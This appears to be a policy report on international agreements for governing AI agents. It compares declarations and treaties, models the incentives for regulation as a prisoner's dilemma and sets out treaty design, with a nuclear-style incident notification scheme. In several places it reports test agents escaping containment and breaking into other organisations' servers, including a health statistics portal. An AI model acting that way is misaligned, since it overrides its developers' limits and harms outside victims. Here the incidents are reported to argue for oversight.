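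The briefing imposed no duties. The Council can adopt binding resolutions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the members disagreed widely. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's representative wanted states to decide on their own controls and to limit the dialogue to governments. That would seem to rule out agreements like the Paris Declaration, which companies sign alongside states.

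The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the UN body with the most technical knowledge of the subject. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It writes an annual report for a separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and can publish shorter briefs in between, such as the one on the Hugging Face incident.

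The panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel can explain to governments why agents escaped from a test, but it can't demand a company's logs, inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop, so it is poorly suited to enforcing an agreement. Because its members do not represent governments or companies, it could still support an agreement, for example by advising on which events count as early signs of loss of control.

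UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further, though his idea is still a proposal. On 22 September, he called for work towards an international framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

### Joint tests by government institutes

The Paris signatories want to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government bodies that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States did not join the Paris Declaration, and China was not a founding member of the network.

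In a joint exercise published in July 2025, institutes in the network tested agents to work out how to do so consistently. Singapore's institute led one part, on whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud when they work in different languages. Britain's led the other, on cybersecurity. The aim was mainly to improve the tests, not to rank models. An agent's score depends on choices such as how many attempts it gets, how much text it may process and which tools it has, so two countries that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

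The exercise concentrated on agents working alone, so it doesn't show how the institutes would test a team or a market of agents. The network would be a sensible place to develop such tests, since a government institute might get access to unreleased agents from several competing developers. However, the institutes cooperate voluntarily, and the network cannot require a developer to provide a model or delay its release.

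### A treaty, a code and other pledges

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the main exception to the pattern of voluntary texts, because it is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but signing alone doesn't bind them to its duties.

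The convention defines an AI system in much the same way as the AI Act, so its definition probably covers most agents. Both exempt research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, but the convention handles research better because its exemption ends if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test agent that escaped and copied patients' records would have a good chance of meeting that condition, though one that only damaged a company's servers might not.

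The treaty has large gaps, though. Each state can choose whether to apply its provisions directly to private companies or to deal with the risks they create through other measures. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence. It relies for enforcement on national oversight bodies and on reports that governments submit to a conference of the parties. It has no system for warning other countries about an incident within hours or days.

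The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Companies that follow this voluntary code test their systems, reduce risks throughout each system's life and share information about incidents. Although the code is older than most commercial agents, developers who follow it also consider "the effects of system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems. The code has no specific rules for groups of agents. Companies can publish comparable reports through the OECD on how they follow the code, but there is no penalty for not reporting.

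Two other instruments involve the American government more closely. The Carolina Principles come from the G20, which includes both the United States and China. It has no inspectors and can't pass binding law, so each government decides what to do with the principles. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a voluntary arrangement between the White House and AI companies. It may influence what those companies do at home, but it gives other states no right to information or help because only one government takes part.

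Companies have also made pledges outside government forums. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development", according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Negotiations began after King Charles III invited participants to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the text. Google, which did not sign in Paris, signed these principles, but they too are only a pledge by companies.

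### How the instruments compare

This table compares the main agreements, and the two UN and technical bodies that could support a future one.

| Instrument or body | Parties | Binding? | Are agents named? | Are groups of agents covered? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration | Nine states, ten companies and four other organisations | No | No, but it mentions growing autonomy | No specific provision | None |
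| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries at launch, and the Commission's president | No | No, but it mentions AI systems that gained unauthorised access | No specific provision | None; it proposes exploring an institution that could enable verification |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, and the EU if it does | Yes | No, but its definition of an AI system is broad | No specific provision | National oversight and reports to the other parties |
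| Hiroshima code | Written by the G7 for developers | No | No, but it mentions tool use | Only through a mention of system interaction | None; companies can publish reports through the OECD |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | No, it gives advice | Its brief on the Hugging Face incident deals with agents | The same brief deals with a group of agents | None |
| Evaluation network | Government institutes and the EU | No | Yes, in a joint exercise | The exercise concentrated on single agents | None |

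The only binding text offers little on urgent incidents, and only nonbinding texts respond to recent ones. None of the four agreements assigns responsibility for testing a group of agents from several companies or for stopping it. The bodies that have examined agents most closely can only advise or cooperate.

The voluntary texts still have some use. A company can add a shutdown mechanism within weeks, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify. The common framework promised in Paris could also produce the definitions and test methods that a treaty would need. But the signatories haven't set a date for reviewing whether anyone kept these promises, so it is hard to tell whether those who haven't yet delivered are just slow or have broken their promises.

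Several governments are already pursuing further international cooperation. On 12 November, the United Kingdom and Norway issued a *Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes AI security and international governance. Libnanews reports in *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) that Britain wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027. The EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk. The Center on International Cooperation also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Neither government signed the Paris Declaration, so even a limited channel between them would fill a gap it leaves.

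## Arguments for and against a binding international agreement

A state that broke a treaty on AI agents would be breaking international law, and the other parties could penalise it, for example by shutting its companies out of their markets. Breaking the voluntary texts of 2026 has no such consequences. More than 300 experts and 90 organisations have issued a Global Call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, limits that no system may cross. According to Just Security, these experts and organisations were particularly concerned about agents. With weeks to go before that deadline, the largest powers still disagree about whether they want binding rules.

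### Where governments stand

The European Commission wants a global agreement. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, argues that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Yet in October she called the EU's rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). These views are consistent if the AI Act is enough for products sold in Europe but not for tests that companies run elsewhere. Still, a foreign government could reply that its own rules are adequate too. EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November and will return to its governance in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

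President Donald Trump accepts some safeguards but rejects strong rules. In early November, according to Reuters, he said that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust". Either version would rule out a binding treaty, but only the first would also rule out strong domestic rules.

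The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of the report, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees this as a chance to discuss global governance with Congress, though she expects it to take time. Congress can pass domestic laws but can't negotiate a treaty, and ratifying one takes a willing president and two thirds of the Senate.

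The Trump administration does regulate across borders when it wants to constrain China. Days before the summit, it issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for certain exports of advanced AI chips. Business Standard says the rule is meant to keep China from using computing power in third countries. This suggests that the administration objects mainly to rules that would bind American developers.

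China supports an international framework in principle. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", in which the United Nations plays an important role and AI always stays under human control. He also announced the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi again called for cooperation on safety and for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

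It is less clear what China would agree to. A framework that depends on consensus lets any major state block a rule it dislikes. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a reference to American chip controls, so China may want those relaxed in return. China is also promoting agents while trying to control them. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026), from the conference where Xi spoke, calls for a new economic model "led by AI agents".

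The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, saw two main obstacles for the UN when it announced a discussion in September (Patrick, Singer and Velasco (2026), *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI*). The United States and China are rivals in AI, and most of the technology belongs to private companies that compete just as hard. A country or company that is careful alone may fall behind its rivals.

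### A two-country example

Suppose two identical countries each decide how strictly to regulate companies that test and run agents. Strict rules make a country lose 2 units, on an arbitrary scale, through slower research and the expense of supervision. Lax rules avoid this loss, but some agents then get out of control and cause 1 unit of harm at home and 3 in the other country. The table shows what a country loses in each case.

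| | The other country is strict | The other country is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **This country is strict** | 2 | 5 |
| **This country is lax** | 1 | 4 |

A country with lax rules loses 1 instead of 2 if the other country is strict, and 4 instead of 5 if the other is lax. Each country therefore does better with lax rules whatever the other does, so both choose them and each loses 4. If both were strict, each would lose only 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

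A promise to be strict doesn't solve the problem, because each government still saves 1 by breaking it. A treaty can solve it if the expected penalty for a violation is more than 1. If the parties catch only half of all violations, the penalty for each one they catch has to be more than 2.

Now suppose that a lax country's harm to itself rises from 1 to 2.5. If the other country is strict, a country then loses 2.5 by being lax and 2 by being strict. If the other country is lax, the losses are 5.5 and 5. Each country will choose strict rules in its own interest, so neither needs a treaty.

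More generally, let c be the cost of strict rules, h the harm a lax country does to itself, and e the harm it does abroad. Countries need something to stop them from defecting when

h < c < h + e

In the first version, c is 2, which is between h (1) and h + e (4). If c is less than h, countries will regulate without an agreement. If c is more than h + e, strict rules cost more than the harm they prevent, and an agreement to adopt them would leave both countries worse off.

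Countries would not all gain or lose equally from a binding agreement. Norway is home to none of the leading AI developers, so strict rules for developers would place little burden on it, while an escaped agent could still reach its hospitals. The United States is home to several of them and would bear much of the burden. This helps explain why Norway launched a call for international controls and the United States did not sign it.

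Companies face a similar problem, because one that paused alone would fall behind the others. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. But Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that even the staff of AI labs "feel powerless to control the pace of change".

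### Arguments for an agreement

OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal, although Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups, warns in *AI Agents & Global Governance* that agents can amplify other threats across borders, such as election interference and disruption of critical infrastructure. It argues in its Just Security article that countries can hardly manage such risks alone. But it also warns against overlooking existing international law, so it does not simply support a new treaty.

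One reply is that potential victims can protect themselves. Suppose better security cuts the harm that a lax country does abroad from 3 to 0.5. If both countries are lax, each loses 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would lose by adopting strict rules. Better security also works against criminals, who would ignore a treaty. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and OpenAI's agents still took full control of one of its servers. Many hospitals and town councils would find it harder to defend themselves, so security can reduce the need for an agreement but probably not remove it.

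Another argument for a binding agreement is that a single country may see too few incidents to notice a pattern. Suppose a fault in a widely used agent causes 12 incidents a year, spread at random over ten countries. If a regulator needs three cases to recognise the pattern, any one country has about an 11% chance of seeing enough. A regulator with reports from all ten countries would see all 12.

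Countries can share incident reports without a treaty, as cybersecurity agencies already do. But voluntary sharing covers only what governments know and are willing to pass on, and companies may not tell them about embarrassing incidents. Requiring companies to report incidents would therefore help more than requiring governments to share the reports. National laws could require companies to report if they covered the same events, including those in internal tests. A treaty would mainly ensure that they did, and that governments passed on reports that embarrassed their own companies.

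Lax rules in one country can also undercut strict rules elsewhere. If Canada required expensive containment for every test, a developer could run its riskiest experiments in a country that didn't. The usual reply is that companies don't move easily, because they need their staff, data centres and customers. The EU can also regulate foreign companies by making safety a condition of selling in its market.

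That reply works well for finished products but is much weaker for agents in testing. A company doesn't need European customers to run an internal experiment, and it can rent computers abroad without moving its staff. Its agents can still reach European systems over the internet. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers OpenAI's unreleased model shows how little a market-based law may achieve for agents in testing.

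### Arguments against an agreement

Opponents can point out that nobody yet knows exactly what to regulate, because governments do not share a definition of an agent and the tests are immature. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) find many existing methods ill-suited to systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals, and they call for a research plan for measuring such systems. A treaty that required every agent to pass a standard test would have to choose among tests that researchers don't trust.

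Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, by Signé and Yee Amezaga of Brookings, a Washington think tank, outlines how agents strain existing forms of governance and what practical oversight should look like. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* describes risks that arise when different companies' agents interact and that current frameworks are not equipped to handle. This gap is a reason to act, but it doesn't show that governments know enough to write good rules for every agent.

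The best answer to the problem of immature definitions is a narrow treaty, such as one that only requires a government to warn another country when software from a test has entered that country's computers. A government can give that warning without a perfect definition of an agent. It would need one to license agents or to decide which of them must pass a test, so immature definitions are a good objection to a general treaty on agents.

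Binding rules may also lock in poor standards. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) considers it premature to put AI governance under one central body, such as an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It favors many overlapping groups, because these can adapt faster and act as natural experiments, and if one group's approach fails, others can carry on. A treaty that fixed a list of tests in February 2025, when the paper was written, would probably look outdated already.

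Treaties can allow for change, though. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can tighten existing limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty each time. Loose networks can also entrench poor standards. Kerry and colleagues offer the internet as a model of governance without a central authority, but they acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. If millions of agents start using a protocol that can't trace a payment to its principal, changing the protocol afterwards may be harder than amending a treaty.

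A third objection is that rivals may cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s but continued a large secret weapons programme. A careful country could follow an AI treaty while its rival secretly trained more powerful agents. In the example, the careful country would lose 5 while the cheater lost 1.

Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, report that American officials and some technology executives fear that slowing down could hand China an advantage. This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that also slows China. Whether such an agreement is worth signing depends on how well each side could detect cheating and what a country would gain by it. Breaking a limit on training might give a country a lead in AI, whereas breaking a ban on letting test agents onto the open internet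 would save some effort but put the country's own networks at risk.

Large companies may gain from strict rules because they can more easily afford to comply. If joint tests cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a company with revenue of $10 million would spend half. A pause could also protect the leading developers' position, so their support for one deserves some suspicion. Countries may similarly worry that an AI treaty could favour those that already have the best models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring the weapons.

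Exempting small companies would reduce the cost but could leave a dangerous agent outside the rules. It would be better to base the duties on what an agent can do, and to share the cost of testing through public institutes. A start-up that sells a calendar assistant would then have few duties, while one that tests hacking agents would need proper containment, however small the company.

Finally, sceptics argue that ordinary national law is enough. At a G20 meeting in September, Michael Kratsios, representing the American government, launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that he warned against treating every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". At the same meeting, Virkkunen argued that Europe and the United States reach similar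 protections, Europe through rules set in advance and the United States through state laws and the courts. In August, for example, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook.

If she is right, countries may converge without a treaty. But the Meta case involved a known company, a product on sale and users inside the country. Liability is much weaker without these, as the hospital's claim against the Singapore company showed. National law also does not solve the problem in the two-country example, because a government can rationally decide not to spend 2 to prevent harm that falls mostly on foreigners.

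### When the problem is agreeing on one standard

Agents from different countries also have to work together. Suppose two countries are choosing a format for agents' identity codes, and the first already uses format A while the second uses format B. If both choose A, the first gains 4 and the second gains 3. If both choose B, the gains are reversed. If they choose different formats, their agents can't identify each other and neither country gains.

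Each country would like the other to switch, so they may argue for years. But once both use A, neither gains by leaving, since even the second country would give up 3 and get nothing. This kind of agreement needs a committee to choose a format, but it doesn't need inspectors or penalties to enforce it. Treating it like an arms treaty would add expense and suspicion for little benefit.

This table sorts some possible subjects of an agreement by the kind of problem they present.

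| Subject | Main problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format of identifiers and logs | Agreeing on one standard | Agents that others can't identify lose business |
| Categories of incident | Agreeing on one standard | Governments can't compare reports that use different categories |
| Reporting one's own incidents | Preventing defection | Silence protects a company's reputation |
| Containing agents during tests | Preventing defection | The developer pays, while outsiders bear part of the harm |
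| Telling a foreign victim who runs an agent | Preventing defection | A government may prefer to protect its own companies |

A single topic can involve both problems. For example, two countries may willingly use the same form for incident reports and still leave out the worst incidents.

### Facts about agents that decide between the cases

The case for a binding agreement depends most on where the harm from agents falls. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own research cluster as well as other companies' systems, so some of the harm from a careless test falls on the developer and its home country. A large country with many computers will bear more of the harm from its agents than a small one will, so the United States may have good reason to require containment even without a treaty. A small country that rents out data centres to foreign developers has less reason, because most of the victims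 will be elsewhere.

Safety measures differ greatly in how much they burden a country. Keeping test agents off the internet is probably a far smaller burden than halting the development of new models for a year. A country may adopt the first measure in its own interest but refuse the second unless its rivals do the same. The case for a treaty is therefore weakest for the least burdensome measures and grows stronger as the burden increases, up to the point where the burden exceeds all the harm the measures would prevent.

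The number of countries that can run dangerous agents also matters. In early 2025, Kerry and colleagues wrote that only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to develop the most advanced models. If that remains true, a deal among a handful of governments could cover most of the risk. If capable agents can soon run on cheap hardware anywhere, a deal among a few governments will miss many of them, and a deal among 190 countries will be very hard to enforce.

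The fourth fact is whether the danger comes from individual agents or from their interactions. A national regulator can test one company's agent but can't easily test how it behaves with agents from several other countries, because it has no power to demand access to those agents. If mixed groups of agents on the open internet fail as often as the teams in the experiments described earlier, governments will need some agreement on joint tests, even if every country has excellent laws.

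On present evidence, there is a good case for binding rules on warning foreign victims and on containing agents that can break into computers. The case for a general licensing system for agents is weak, because governments would have to rely on tests that don't yet work well.

### Options short of a global treaty

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests or registrations and keeps its own rules. For instance, if Japan's safety institute had tested a purchasing agent, Norway could let the agent deal with Norwegian banks without testing it again. This would save money and help small companies in particular. But developers might all go to the least demanding institute. To prevent this in aviation, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them meet an international minimum. Agents would need a similar minimum, so mutual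 recognition would still require some common standards.

A small coalition could move faster. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among countries that are already economic and security allies. The example can be extended to four countries, with a lax country's 3 of foreign harm spread equally over the other three. If all four are lax, each loses 4 (1 from its own agents and 1 from each of the other countries). If three adopt strict rules, each of the three loses 3 (2 for the rules and 1 from the outsider's agents), so the coalition is worth forming even though one country stays out.

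But the outsider then loses only 1, less than any member. Each member is also tempted to leave, because it would lose 2 instead of 3 if the others stayed strict. The coalition can counter this by penalizing outsiders, for example by denying agents from lax countries access to its banks and public services. That works if the loss of business is greater than the 1 that a country saves with lax rules.

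The countries that have called for control of frontier AI are a less effective coalition than this example suggests, because the four countries in the example are all equally likely to cause harm. As Stanciuc notes, neither the United States nor China signed the call. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate that puts total AI investment at $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. Without the two leading countries, the coalition consists mostly of potential victims. It can set conditions for access to its markets, but regulating its own members would do little about the source of the harm.

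Soft law, meaning commitments that no court enforces, can include countries that refuse to join a treaty. APEC's members include the United States and China. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired its senior officials' meeting, said that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI issues, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Companies have also tried this approach. At the end of September, after a meeting at the White House, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026)).

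Such promises can hold if the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. In the two-country example, suppose both countries start out strict, and each will turn lax for good if the other cheats. A cheater saves 1 in the first year, then loses 4 instead of 2 in every later year, so any government that cares about the next few years does better by not cheating. But the threat only works if the other country notices the cheating, and an unsafe product on sale is much easier to notice than an unsafe test inside a company. Carrying out the threat would also expose everyone else to a second country's careless agents, so suspending cooperation on trade or chips would usually be a better response.

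## What an international agreement would have to contain

Even a short treaty on AI agents, one that only required countries to contain dangerous agents and warn foreign victims, would have to specify which agents it covers, when the duties begin, who carries them out and how the rules change as the technology does. Researchers have published several detailed designs for AI treaties, but most regulate large models, so a treaty on agents would also have to borrow from other fields, especially nuclear safety and aviation.

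### The conditional treaty of 2025

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and uses them to design a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could train models above a set compute threshold only under supervision. Public AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use, making it harder to train a large model unnoticed. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to take part.

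The design's strengths are that it allows governments to act before anyone is hurt and relies largely on institutes that already exist. But it was made for models, so a company that builds a thousand agents on an approved model and gives them administrator passwords has no duties under it.

Stricter proposals have the same gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text that would postpone the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines when countries could relax such limits, which it says would probably still allow the use of systems at least as powerful as today's. Companies could therefore keep running their current agents as they do now.

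A September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation focuses on agents instead. It recommends standard identifiers, tests of interacting agents, automatic containment, early reporting, and incentives such as insurance. It is a list of priorities rather than a treaty, but it covers much of what the conditional treaty leaves out.

### Which agents the treaty covers

Most proposals use compute to decide which systems they cover. Officials can measure it because the chips come from a few suppliers. But the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

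A small open model shows what such a threshold can miss. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

A training-compute threshold of 10²³ operations would cover this model, but thresholds of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ would not. Suppose the developer publishes the weights and someone runs 5,000 copies to search hospital websites for security flaws. The model's compute figure would stay the same, because it counts only training. Adding the compute that the copies use wouldn't help much. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and each token takes two operations per weight, the 5,000 copies together would need about 79 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, counting only the text they write.

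A capability threshold is closer to the actual risk because it is based on what a model can do, but capabilities are hard to test. Scholefield and colleagues cite the argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. Testing a single copy of a model can also miss what a group of copies can do together.

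A third option is to look at how someone uses the model. The treaty could cover agents that act without a person approving each step, if they also have dangerous access, such as hacking tools or control of industrial equipment, or if more than, for example, 100 of them work under common direction. This table compares the three options, with the compute threshold set at 10²⁵.

| Case | Compute | Capability | Autonomy, access and number |
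|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 copies of the small open model search hospital websites for flaws | Missed | Probably missed if testers examine one copy | Covered |
| An unreleased frontier model answers chemists' questions in a sealed laboratory | Covered | Covered | Missed, because it takes no actions |
| Hundreds of agents on a research model take a hacking test | Depends on the model's training | Probably covered | Covered |
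| 5,000 agents translate a shop's product pages | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Covered, although they are probably harmless |
| 30 rival shops each use one pricing agent | Depends on the models | Depends on the models | Missed, because nobody directs them all |

The access condition has to cover test environments too. OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline, so a rule for agents "with internet access" would not have applied to them until they escaped. The treaty would also need to prevent anyone from splitting 5,000 agents among 50 shell companies, which is the purpose of the words "common direction."

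No single threshold works for every duty. Compute or capability is a sensible basis for developers' duties, because the developer knows both. For operators, the companies that run agents, a better basis is how autonomous the agents are, what they can access and how many are running. A duty to report an escape needs no threshold for the model, because the escape itself triggers the duty.

Red lines like those the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* advocates don't need a threshold either. For instance, a ban on agents copying themselves onto other people's computers would apply to every model regardless of size. Such bans would be a useful addition, but they don't specify which precautions a company should take beforehand.

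### When the duties begin

A treaty's duties could begin when a model is released, when it is first used internally or when its training starts. Release is the easiest moment for outsiders to observe, but by then an agent may already have reached other people's computers during a test.

An agreement that applies only from internal use onward may still start too late if "use" means work that begins after training, because developers now give models tools during training. In May, one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet while it was being trained.

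Starting every duty with the first training step would be excessive, though, since a model that can barely form sentences doesn't need a test for hacking. The treaty could instead match each duty to the moment the danger appears:

- A developer protects the weights from theft from the start of a large training run.
- It contains the model from the first time the model can use tools, whether in training or later.
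- It tests groups of agents before it lets them work together on real tasks.
- It publishes its findings when it releases the model.

Companies will object that outside testers could leak secrets or delay training. The conditional treaty addresses the risk of leaks by leaving the most in-depth tests to public bodies with security clearance. Testing could still delay training, so the treaty should set time limits for both the testers and the developer.

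### What developers, operators and states must do

Developers above the threshold would have to keep test agents in a closed environment, watch for escapes and be able to stop every copy. The duty to watch is essential, because a duty only to report incidents rewards companies that don't look for them. For this reason, recommended amendments to California's SB 53, published with Herbosch's article on the EU's reporting rules, would require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The agreement would also need a technical standard for stopping agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes one candidate, ISO/IEC 8200, which covers the basics of making an AI system controllable from outside.

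The group tests should use the same number of agents, the same shared memory and the same tools as the planned work, and include planted errors and examples of cheating. For a model with strong hacking skills, a public institute should run or observe the tests. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so governments would have to accept each other's results. Governments could accept these results more confidently if a foreign institute repeated a sample of the tests.

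Operators would have to name a person who can stop their agents at any hour, keep logs, and test any group of agents that meets the treaty's conditions. Many won't realise that their system includes someone else's agents. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it controls its whole system when a customer or supplier is using an agent to deal with it. An operator can't test every outside agent, but it can test its own against hostile or faulty ones and limit what outside agents can make them do.

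States would have to turn these duties into national law that binds private companies. The Council of Europe's convention leaves this largely optional. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects this to limit the convention's effectiveness. States would also need an authority with real powers. The recommendations for California, for example, would let officials demand records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and require developers to keep evidence for five years.

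### Telling other countries

The best model for a notification clause is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). The agency's members adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation.

Under the convention, a state must give notice if radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in an amount that could matter for another state's safety. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where, then promptly send them further details and updates. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, and there is no minimum amount of damage.

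The equivalent for agents would be unauthorised entry into a computer in another country, or an escape that makes such entry likely. But the nuclear convention largely lets the state where the accident happened judge whether it is significant abroad, and a government may be tempted to protect a national company. A list of events that always require notice would leave governments less discretion. The World Health Organization's rules, for example, require notice of even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose three such events for AI: a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the model.

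Gomez and colleagues also sort incidents by the international response they need. By their criteria, five of the ten incidents they assessed needed international coordination, two needed only a warning to other countries, and three needed neither. This would keep the system from treating every faulty agent as an emergency. Gomez and colleagues would also combine incidents that share a cause, as EU rules for banks already do, so a developer couldn't dismiss a series of small intrusions one by one.

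Near misses are harder to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares definitions and finds that several incident databases include events that nearly caused harm. A treaty could require quarterly summaries of near misses, and immediate notice only when the same fault may exist in another company's agents.

The duty to notify also needs a named recipient. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the breach of its health statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The nuclear convention requires each state to name a contact point available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list. Under an AI treaty, the developer should also warn the owner of the affected computer directly, because a message that passes through two governments may arrive too late for the owner to block a stolen password.

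The nuclear convention uses the words "forthwith" and "promptly" but sets no deadline in hours. Under aviation rules, investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious accident and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. A treaty on agents could combine the two approaches by requiring prompt notice first and setting deadlines for later reports.

| Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report | What it contains |
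|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The owner of the computer, the developer's government, affected states and the treaty's secretariat | What happened, whether the agents are still running, and whom to call |
| 72 hours | The same recipients | Methods, stolen passwords, suspected cause and protective steps |
| 30 days | Affected states and the secretariat | Preliminary findings and the relevant logs |
| 12 months | The public | Final findings, without details that would help an attacker |

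"Discovery" should mean the moment when anyone responsible for running or monitoring the agents sees the signs. Otherwise a company could delay the deadline by not telling its managers.

The nuclear convention also requires states to share available weather data, because the wind affects where radiation goes. For agents, the closest equivalent is a list of the passwords and security flaws they are using, which shows what computers they could enter next. Attackers could use this list too. The convention allows a state to mark information as confidential, and an AI treaty could limit the list to victims and security agencies until the computers' owners have fixed the flaws. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria, which are too many for a first-day report, but using them in later reports would make those reports easier to compare.

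Companies may still not report incidents if doing so can lead to a fine. Aviation investigations aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and Herbosch suggests that AI regulators could similarly protect companies from sanctions when they report. The protection should cover only the regulator's penalties, because if it also blocked victims' lawsuits, a company could avoid paying for the damage by reporting on time.

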